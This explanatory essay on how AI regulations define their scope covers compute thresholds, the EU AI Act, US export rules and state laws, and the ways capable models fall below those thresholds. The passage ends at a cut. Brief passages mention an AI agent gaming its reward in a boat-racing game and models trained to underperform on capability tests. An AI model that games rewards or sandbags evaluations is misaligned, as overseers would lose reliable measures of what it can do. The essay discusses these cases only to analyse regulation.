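# What AI controls cover: capability thresholds compared with rules for enablers and intermediaries

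## How a rule decides whom it covers

Controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are the laws, export rules and agency policies that governments use to supervise or restrict the building, sale and use of AI systems. Examples include the European Union's AI Act and the American export rules on advanced chips. Every control contains a scoping rule, which decides which things, actors or acts it covers. Many scoping rules are capability thresholds, which apply once some measurable sign of capability passes a set number, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, the performance of a chip or the size of a developer. Others cover people or firms because of their role in someone else's activity. Such a rule can cover a firm that resells chips, rents out servers or hosts models for download, even if the firm never builds a powerful system itself.

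Both approaches base their rules on something a regulator can observe, because it cannot observe risk directly. Whether a new model will help somebody carry out a cyberattack depends on what the model can do, who obtains it and what they want, and nobody can establish those facts before the model exists. A regulator can, however, observe a developer's computing bill, its headcount, or the address of a data centre's customer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report on how the state might regulate the most capable models, describes the design problem as deciding which entities must comply with which obligations, so that the burden on each stays in proportion to the risk.

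### Trigger, addressee and duty

Any such rule has a trigger (the fact that makes the rule apply), an addressee (whoever must then act) and a duty (what the addressee must do). These can vary independently. A critic who calls a threshold too low may only think that the duty it triggers is too heavy.

The AI Act's trigger for large models is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. Above 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The addressee is the company that provides the model. Its duties include assessing and mitigating systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

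A customer-check duty on a data centre works differently. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule on renting out advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule is triggered only if two conditions are met. Someone must know that controlled chips are bound for a data centre, and the data centre must be giving a company based in, or ultimately owned from, China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance. This is the agency's measure of computing power summed over many chips. The rule applies first to the exporter, who needs a licence. An exporter who ships without one must tell the data centre to follow the agency's know-your-customer guidance by establishing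 who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre later starts serving such a company, the rule also applies to the data centre's owner or operator.

The AI Act and the BIS rule both use a numerical threshold, but they apply it to different things. The AI Act measures something the regulated party made, and a training run crosses 10²⁵ FLOP regardless of what anyone believes about it. In the BIS rule, the figure measures something the exporter lets another party use, and it matters only in combination with who that party is and what the exporter knows. Because the rule includes a knowledge standard, the level of awareness at which an actor becomes liable, an exporter's liability for the same shipment can depend on what it knew.

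Whom a rule covers matters as much as what triggers it. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that interventions work better the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. A model's developer is well placed to test the model but not to know who is renting servers in another country under another firm's name.

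### Proxies and their errors

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk a rule is meant to address. AI law usually uses training compute, and the case for it is mostly practical. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that developers can estimate compute before training, that others can verify it afterwards, and that its cost keeps small companies and academics below the threshold. They concede that it does not track every risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) says that training compute is easy to measure reliably but may be a poor guide to risk, while statistics on how people use a model after release may track risk well but be hard to collect.

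A rule that relies on a proxy can be over-inclusive, covering cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, or under-inclusive, leaving out cases that its purpose does give reason to cover. The terms come from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains them with H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. If the rule exists only to spare visitors from diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive because it bans vehicles that emit none. If it exists to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive because people can carry speakers in by hand.

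Covering some harmless cases or missing some harmful ones is not a sufficient reason to throw out a rule. Schauer gives the example of a speed limit. Some driving above 55 miles an hour is safe and some below it is dangerous, yet drivers and police can apply "55" far more consistently than "drive safely". An under-inclusive rule may still leave a large gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing training-compute regimes and finds that none of them attaches any obligation to inference, which means running a model after it has been trained.

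Lowering a threshold can catch more dangerous models, but it also flags more safe ones. Suppose developers release 1,000 models, 20 of which are dangerous. A high threshold flags 30 models, 16 of them dangerous. A threshold ten times lower flags 200 models, 18 of them dangerous.

| Invented example: 1,000 models, 20 dangerous | High threshold | Threshold ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Models flagged | 30 | 200 |
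| Dangerous models flagged | 16 | 18 |
| Share of dangerous models caught | 16/20 = 80% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Share of flags that are right | 16/30 ≈ 53% | 18/200 = 9% |
| Harmless models flagged | 14 | 182 |
| Dangerous models missed | 4 | 2 |

Recall is the share of dangerous models that the rule catches, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. Lowering the threshold raises recall from 80% to 90% and cuts precision from about 53% to 9%. The regulator takes on 170 more models to find two more dangerous ones, or 85 for each.

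Whether the lower line is worth having depends on the duty. Let *c* be the burden of the duty for one model and *b* the harm avoided by catching one dangerous model. The lower line is worth having if 2*b* exceeds 170*c*, which means *b* must be more than 85 times *c*. A one-page registration could easily meet this condition, but months of outside testing might not. This is a good reason to accept the position of Pistillo and colleagues that a compute threshold should serve as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, not as an end in itself. A light duty can apply to all 200 models, and heavier duties only to those that look worrying on inspection.

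Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, summarising workshops on the regulation of frontier AI in 2023, describe two ways to build such a system. A legislature can write a narrow definition and add criteria that bring in more models, or it can write a broad definition and let companies qualify for exemption, much as American copyright law shields online services that run a notice-and-takedown system. In the invented example, the second approach would require the developers of 182 harmless models to show that they qualify, which is tolerable only if they can do so quickly.

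The table includes the figure of 20, which a real regulator never sees. A regulator can count the models it flags, and it will hear from developers who think their models were wrongly flagged. Nobody complains about missed models until something goes wrong, so the regulator will probably face steadier pressure to correct over-inclusion than under-inclusion. The table also counts only models. It leaves out the firm that supplied the chips for one of the 20, and moving the threshold will not bring that firm under the rule.

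### The actors along the chain

An enabler is an actor whose goods, services or work make another actor's risky activity possible or easier. An intermediary is an enabler that stands between a supplier and a user, such as a reseller, a cloud provider or a model host. A non-obvious contributor adds to a risk, but the rules about AI developers and chips do not name it. This last label depends on the law as much as on the actor, so it no longer applies once a rule names the contributor.

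*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the industry as a network of organisations. One organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and the recipient is downstream. The table below applies the definitions above to most of the roles the paper lists, plus the traders and hosts who pass chips and models along.

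| Stage | Actors | Place in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | Designers such as NVIDIA, foundries such as TSMC | Enablers |
| Chip trade | Distributors and resellers | Intermediaries |
| Computing power | Cloud providers and data-centre operators | Intermediaries |
| Data | Data suppliers and annotation firms such as Scale AI | Enablers, often non-obvious |
| Model development | Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral | Usual addressees of model thresholds |
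| Testing, tooling and finance | Test contractors, software suppliers, investors | Enablers, often non-obvious |
| Modification and distribution | Firms that adapt, host or resell access to models | Enablers; hosts and resellers are intermediaries |
| Final use | Application builders, businesses, consumers | Users, whose acts may cause the harm |

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) uses "intermediary" more narrowly, only for specialised services, such as automated data labelling or model monitoring, that fit between the suppliers of data, models and infrastructure. The wider sense suits questions of scope better, because a chip reseller and a model host pose the same problem for a regulator in that each passes on powerful technology it did not make.

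A single company can occupy several rows. OpenAI, for instance, does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot. A scoping rule therefore works better if it assigns duties by role rather than by type of company. Otherwise, a cloud provider that also trains models will be subject to the duties for only one of those roles.

Nobody has a complete map of these actors. Cen and colleagues began with 36 model providers, searched public documents for their relationships, and ended with more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. They acknowledge that private deals are missing and that coverage is densest around the large model providers. Coverage is presumably thinnest for small resellers and shell companies, which have little reason to issue press releases, so a regulator who wanted to reach them would start with the least information.

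### Two accounts of why scope fails

The older account comes from banking. During the financial crisis, the economist Charles Goodhart (2008) argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* that an effective rule penalises firms inside its perimeter relative to those just outside, and so drives business outside. An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report Goodhart co-wrote, sets out the steps. Effective regulation lowers the returns of regulated firms. Customers and capital then move to unregulated substitutes, and the regulated firms open connected operations outside the perimeter to keep that business, as banks did with off-balance-sheet investment vehicles before 2007. In a panic, the money rushes back, which makes the crisis worse.

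Something similar happened in Britain in the early 1970s, when "fringe banks" outside the framework of controls took over much of the property lending. When the property market collapsed in autumn 1973, the fringe banks collapsed too. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder ones, and the Banking Act of 1979 extended the regulatory boundary to all banks.

According to the same appendix, numerical thresholds invite one form of this behaviour, in which activity clusters just below the size at which a rule applies. Toner and Fist give the example of American banks' duty to report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into small ones. They expect AI developers to find similarly inventive ways to account for compute if strict duties depend on the total.

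*Border Problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) adds a second porous boundary, the one between states. The trade in computing power crossed both boundaries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had itself advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

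A commentary on VoxEU, an economics site, argues that a perimeter used for control "inexorably ceases to be useful" once firms can shift activity around it. Goodhart's own view is milder. He thinks good design can reduce how much activity shifts, above all by placing the boundary where people cannot easily replace what lies inside it with what lies outside, and by using graded responses instead of a single trigger point. He even sees avoidance as a healthy sign, since a rule that nobody tries to escape may be having no effect.

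Displacement is a more serious objection to AI controls than it was to many bank rules. When foreign banks financed the Canary Wharf office project in London, British regulators were relieved, because they wanted to keep their own banks from failing and foreign banks carried the risk. But if development of a dangerous model moves abroad, the model could still harm the people the regulator wants to protect.

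*The Governance Misspecification Problem* offers a newer account, in which governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails, so that the rule's effects no longer serve its purpose. The name comes from technical AI safety. Researchers at OpenAI once rewarded an AI agent for points in a boat-racing game because they assumed that scoring points would go along with winning. The agent learned to circle endlessly through the same bonuses without finishing the race.

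The article's most instructive case is the American export control on supercomputers. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary commercial machines soon reached that speed, and the rule became over-inclusive, blocking sales of machines that foreign buyers could get elsewhere. The government raised the threshold six times, to 85,000 MTOPS in 2000, about 436 times the original.

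The article forecasts that a fixed compute threshold will both cover more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper and miss a growing number of capable models as training methods improve. This forecast is based on the supercomputer case and past cost trends. How quickly the threshold fails will depend on how fast computing costs fall and training methods improve.

The two accounts overlap, since evasion is one way for a proxy to lose its connection with its purpose. But cheaper hardware can make a threshold obsolete even if nobody evades it, and the remedies differ accordingly. Against simple ageing, *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends frequent review, quick updating and a statement of purpose in the text of the rule. Against displacement, a legislature may also need to change whom the rule covers, so that it includes those who supply the activity where it has moved. Updating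 the number also fails when the quantity being measured no longer suits the rule's purpose. By the late 1990s engineers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a buyer could exceed any MTOPS limit with machines that each fell below it. The government nevertheless kept the measure until 2006.

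## Thresholds based on training compute

Unlike the speed measured under the American supercomputer rule, training compute is a total number of calculations, so a developer cannot get under a limit by linking many slower machines or running them for longer. Two common ways to work out the total are from the size of the model and its training data, and from the chips used and how long they ran.

### Estimating the total

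A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the forward pass at about two operations per parameter and the backward pass at about twice that, or four. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, training compute *C* is therefore:

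*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it omits some computation that grows with the length of the texts. Erben and colleagues included that computation and got 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the formula's estimate was only about 6% too low.

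Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these, *N* is the number of active parameters. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full trillion parameters in the formula would give 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 31 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

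*D* counts every token the model processes, including repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an unnamed model trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, which makes *D* about 10 trillion. They also show that a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. Training a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while training one with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

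The other method multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran in seconds, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed 40% utilisation, the chips would have taken about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues describe as usual for a leading model.

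Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both estimates and that the regulator take their mean, but the body of the study specifies a geometric mean and the annex a harmonic one. The choice could decide a close case. For example, estimates of 0.85 × 10²⁵ and 1.19 × 10²⁵ have a geometric mean just above 10²⁵ and a harmonic mean just below it.

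The European Commission lets providers use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider could thus report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵. The effect is modest because the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace a 30% error equals roughly two months of growth.

### What the laws do at each line

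The EU has two compute thresholds. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines had suggested 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission says it raised the figure because the models it had found below 10²³ were research projects by non-commercial groups, which it did not think the Act should cover.

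The lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech well does not count as general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, while an unusually versatile model does even if it was trained with less than 10²³. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though the requirements are lighter for open-source releases. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

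The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, for systemic risk. Strictly, the law presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, keeps that number. A package of amendments took effect the same day, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it did not defer the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching them since 2 August 2026. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, though Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model before the duties began. Kimi K2 is below it, at less than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

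The European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, the provider must keep tracking compute throughout the model's development, since later training can push the total over the threshold.

The provider may try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It bears the burden of proof and would normally offer actual or forecast benchmark scores to show that the model is not among the most advanced. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a capable model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties, not as grounds for exemption. The duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts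 change substantially.

The standard for "most advanced" changes as models improve, so this procedure can correct for a fixed compute threshold. A provider that used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 could argue that its model was no longer among the most advanced because others had been trained with far more compute, and the Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. The correction applies to one model at a time, at the provider's expense. This approach resembles the broad definition with exemptions that Toner and Fist described.

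The American state laws set thresholds ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its developer must publish information about the model and report serious safety incidents, and developers with revenue above a set level have further duties. Unlike EU law, SB 53 doesn't let developers rebut their classification, so it covers a developer above the compute threshold even if its model turns out to be mediocre. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. The decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold for its duties to assess and reduce risk over a system's life.

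That figure first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to notify the federal government when they planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report how they protected its weights (the file of trained parameters) and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold as of July 2024, though outside researchers had estimated that one biological model was above the lower threshold.

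### Heim and Koessler's first filter

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for these thresholds. They start with scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text. Models that predict better also tend to do better on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if somebody misuses them or if they fail where people rely on them. Heim and Koessler accept that all three relationships are loose. Larger models have done worse on some tasks, and some abilities seem to arrive suddenly. The risk from a given ability also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

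They do not claim, then, that compute is the best measure of risk. Capability tests come closer to it. But nobody can run such a test on a model that does not exist yet, and a developer can choose the tests that flatter its model or train it to do badly on them. A developer knows its compute budget in advance, because it has to reserve the chips. It also gains little by cutting compute merely to avoid the law, since with the same methods less compute means a weaker model. (Better methods are another matter, which the next section takes up.)

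Outsiders can in principle check the figure too, because a cloud company can know how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model's design or data. But Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone authority to obtain such data from cloud companies, and they think thorough verification would probably require new laws or international agreements. Until then, regulators must rely mostly on the figure the developer reports, plus a few indirect signs, such as a model that performs better than its declared compute would suggest.

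Heim and Koessler also estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, assuming a low rental price for chips and leaving out staff and experiments. Nearly all academics are unable to afford this, but a well-funded start-up could reach at least the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The amount of computation a dollar buys has been doubling about every two years, so a fixed threshold exempts fewer small developers each year.

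Heim and Koessler conclude from these strengths and weaknesses that a crude measure that is easy to apply should trigger only light, provisional duties, while a more exact measure can justify heavier and lasting ones. Crossing a compute threshold should oblige a company to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards it needs. A regulator may demand some precautions at once, such as protecting the weights from theft, provided that the company can drop them if the tests reveal nothing alarming. Regulation in other fields already works this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union, although user numbers are only a rough guide to the harm a platform does.

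Heim and Koessler cite Hooker (2024), who doubts that compute tracks risk well and expects thresholds to become obsolete quickly. They reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role they give thresholds, which is to serve as a first filter. This reply works for over-inclusion, because a harmless model caught by the filter can be exempted after later tests. It is much weaker for under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches those tests. Anyone who accepts the first-filter argument therefore has a reason either to set the threshold fairly low and keep the initial duties light, or to give the regulator another way to bring models under review.

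Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Act is also stricter than Heim and Koessler recommend, because the duty to mitigate risks applies as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold. To reconcile this with their view, they suggest that the codes of practice under the Act should vary the required measures according to test results.

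### What counts as training

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations is hard to apply until regulators decide which operations count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training, the long first run that gives a model its general abilities, because the scaling laws describe pre-training. They added that later fine-tuning usually increased the total by only about 1% (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model), and that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so each round would require a new measurement. They also acknowledged that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

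A year later, the second of those reasons looked weaker. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training to improve its reasoning. They propose counting every operation that directly updates the released model's parameters, at any stage, and every operation that creates training material specific to that model's current state. The European Commission goes further and generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It treats everything the provider does after the start of pre-training, including updates after release, as work on one model. When another company does the further training, a separate one-third rule applies, which is covered in the section on people who modify models.

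| Compute spent on | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and the provider's later training | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Leave out if other models could use it | Count, including discarded samples |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Leave out | Leave out |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | Leave out | Leave out |
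| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one | Leave out | Leave out |
| Existing models combined into a new one | Depends on the method | Count |

Sources disagree most about synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. The preamble to the AI Act includes generating this data among the activities whose compute counts. Erben and colleagues would still leave out reusable data. They argue that an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given text, and that a company that buys such data should not get a lower total than one that makes its own. The Commission counts the forward passes that produced private data. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

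A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer trains a model the size of Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, one trillion of which were generated by a second model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. To get one trillion good tokens, the developer had the second model generate ten trillion and discarded the rest. Generating each token takes one forward pass, or two operations per parameter, so generating all ten trillion took 2 × (405 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

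| Invented case | Total | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Training only, as Erben and colleagues would count it | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training plus private synthetic data, as the Commission counts it | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| The same model, if the developer makes the data public | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No |

The last row follows from the Commission's exception for public data, which it justifies by saying that it may be impossible to distinguish such data from the rest of the internet. The exception is reasonable for someone who finds the data online, but it also seems to let the company that produced the data lower its own total by publishing it, without changing the model.

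The two sets of rules largely agree on data that a model generates for its own training. Erben and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, and learning from that move took about 10¹¹, about 540 times fewer. A count limited to the learning step would miss almost all of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play because the moves were useful mainly to the program that made them. Language-model developers now use reinforcement learning in which a model practises on problems and learns from its own attempts, so the same question arises for language models.

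Repeated runs are less contentious. A developer may train dozens of small trial models before the final one, and both sets of rules exclude these from the count if their only contribution is what the engineers learn from them. This ties the count to one model, but the total can greatly understate the compute used to develop it.

Training compute is harder to count when developers combine models, either by averaging their parameters or by joining them into a mixture of experts. If the averaged models share a base model, Erben and colleagues would count the base model's compute once and add the extra compute used to train each variant. In their mixture-of-experts example, a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's rule seems to give a total of 10²⁶ FLOP, because it includes the compute behind any existing weights. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest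 model, giving 10²⁵ FLOP, because joining models mostly pools abilities they already have. They admit that a developer could exploit this by spreading compute across many slightly smaller models, but they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so. They also worry that counting all the compute would discourage a useful technique.

To limit paperwork, they would excuse developers from tracking in detail any operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. This saves effort when a developer is far from the threshold, but near it, the untracked operations could determine whether the developer has crossed it. For example, a developer that had tracked 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used as much as 1.1 × 10²⁵.

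### Moving the line

There is no reliable public count of the models above each threshold, because most developers do not disclose their compute. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported more than 10²⁵ (Inflection-2), and a few others, including GPT-4, that outsiders had estimated to be above it. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported talk of "tens of models" passing the threshold in the coming months. Erben and colleagues had projected the number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, but their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range for a regulator to use in planning how many staff to hire.

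The evidence for 10²⁶ is even weaker. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year from the level of Llama 3.1 405B, it would have passed 10²⁶ by about the spring of 2025. This extrapolation suggests that the American and Korean thresholds, which covered no models when the figure was first set, now apply to at least the largest ones.

The EU can change its threshold without a new act of parliament. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on press reports of an internal note. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but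 that the Commission had not committed to one.

It is unclear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered over time. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, and cheaper chips are a reason to raise it. Evidence that the models already covered are harmless would be another reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler criticise the Act for naming "increased hardware efficiency" as a ground for change without separating these effects. Cheaper chips change who can afford 10²⁵ operations, but not what a model trained with that much compute can do.

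Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ because 10²⁵ covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the threshold twice a year. Since the largest runs grow four- to fivefold annually, each review would have to allow for compute to roughly double before the next one. They also consider a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. This rule would never be out of date, but developers could not know in advance whether it would cover them, and a leading company could change the threshold for everyone else by choosing when to disclose a large run.

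Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would help only temporarily. At fourfold growth a year, the largest runs increase tenfold in about 20 months, so the new threshold would soon be as low relative to them as the old one was. The change would also exempt Llama 3.1 405B and every other model between the two thresholds, unless the Commission designated them individually.

Whether that is a loss depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to show regulators what is coming should rise with the largest training runs, and older models can drop out once people understand them. If the aim is to cover every model that can do a certain kind of harm, the threshold should fall as training methods improve, and the number of regulated models will grow each year. Erben and colleagues choose the first purpose and would leave the spread of older capabilities to other rules. The Act's definition of high-impact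 capabilities supports them because it refers to the most advanced models. But a model that could help someone make a weapon remains just as useful for that when a better one appears, and by then more people can probably obtain it.

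## How capable systems fall below a compute threshold

A compute threshold is a good proxy for capability only while models of similar capability need similar amounts of training compute. Estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI suggest that this relationship has weakened considerably since 2023. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart.

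| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score (range) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 (122–134) | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 (140–148) | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 (144–154) | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 (146–158) | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 (143–152) | No |
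| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 (145–155) | No |

DeepSeek-V3.2 took a fifth as much compute to train as GPT-4 and scores 20 points higher, yet on these figures only GPT-4, of the two, is above the EU's threshold. Epoch labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. If the Grok 4 estimate is even roughly right, xAI used about a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek for a similar score. On Epoch's estimate, GPT-5 would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. The European Commission might calculate higher totals for the two Chinese models, since it counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data and Epoch may not.

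### Better algorithms

Part of the gap comes from algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to measure its growth. Researchers can track how much compute a fixed level of capability requires, or how much capability a fixed amount of compute buys. The first measure matters more for a threshold. If the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then a capability that once took *C*₀ will take, after *t* years,

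*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

A legislature that wants to keep covering that capability has to divide its threshold by *g* every year.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites figures from 3 to 60. A capability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later if *g* is 3, and about 2.8 × 10²¹ if *g* is 60.

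*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) helps to explain the spread. The study covered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated each model's training compute as 6 × *N* × *D* and recorded its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A regression then attributed the log-odds of each score to compute, release period, developer and factors specific to the model. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%.

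They found that progress shared across the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, which is near the bottom of the range. But some developers got up to 61 times more out of their compute than small developers typically did. Even within one company, after allowing for release dates, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th.

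These differences matter most for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the test, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²¹. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, though Mertens and colleagues don't give the details of this result. A score of 15% is low, so neither figure shows that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities has fallen at the same rate.

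*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason not to extrapolate from one rate. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. The paper's experiments suggest that the gain depends on the size of the training run and could be as small as 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year, at 10¹⁶ FLOP. At 2023 compute levels, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from a single change, from an older network design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. If a regulator lowers a threshold by a fixed percentage each year, the threshold may therefore be too strict for a long time and then suddenly far too lax.

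*The Closing Window* considers the extreme case, in which one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and compute-based regulation probably becomes impossible. Even a single NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier. Cutting that to one year would require an 800-fold improvement in efficiency, which would take about six years if *g* is 3 and less than two if *g* is 60.

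### Distillation

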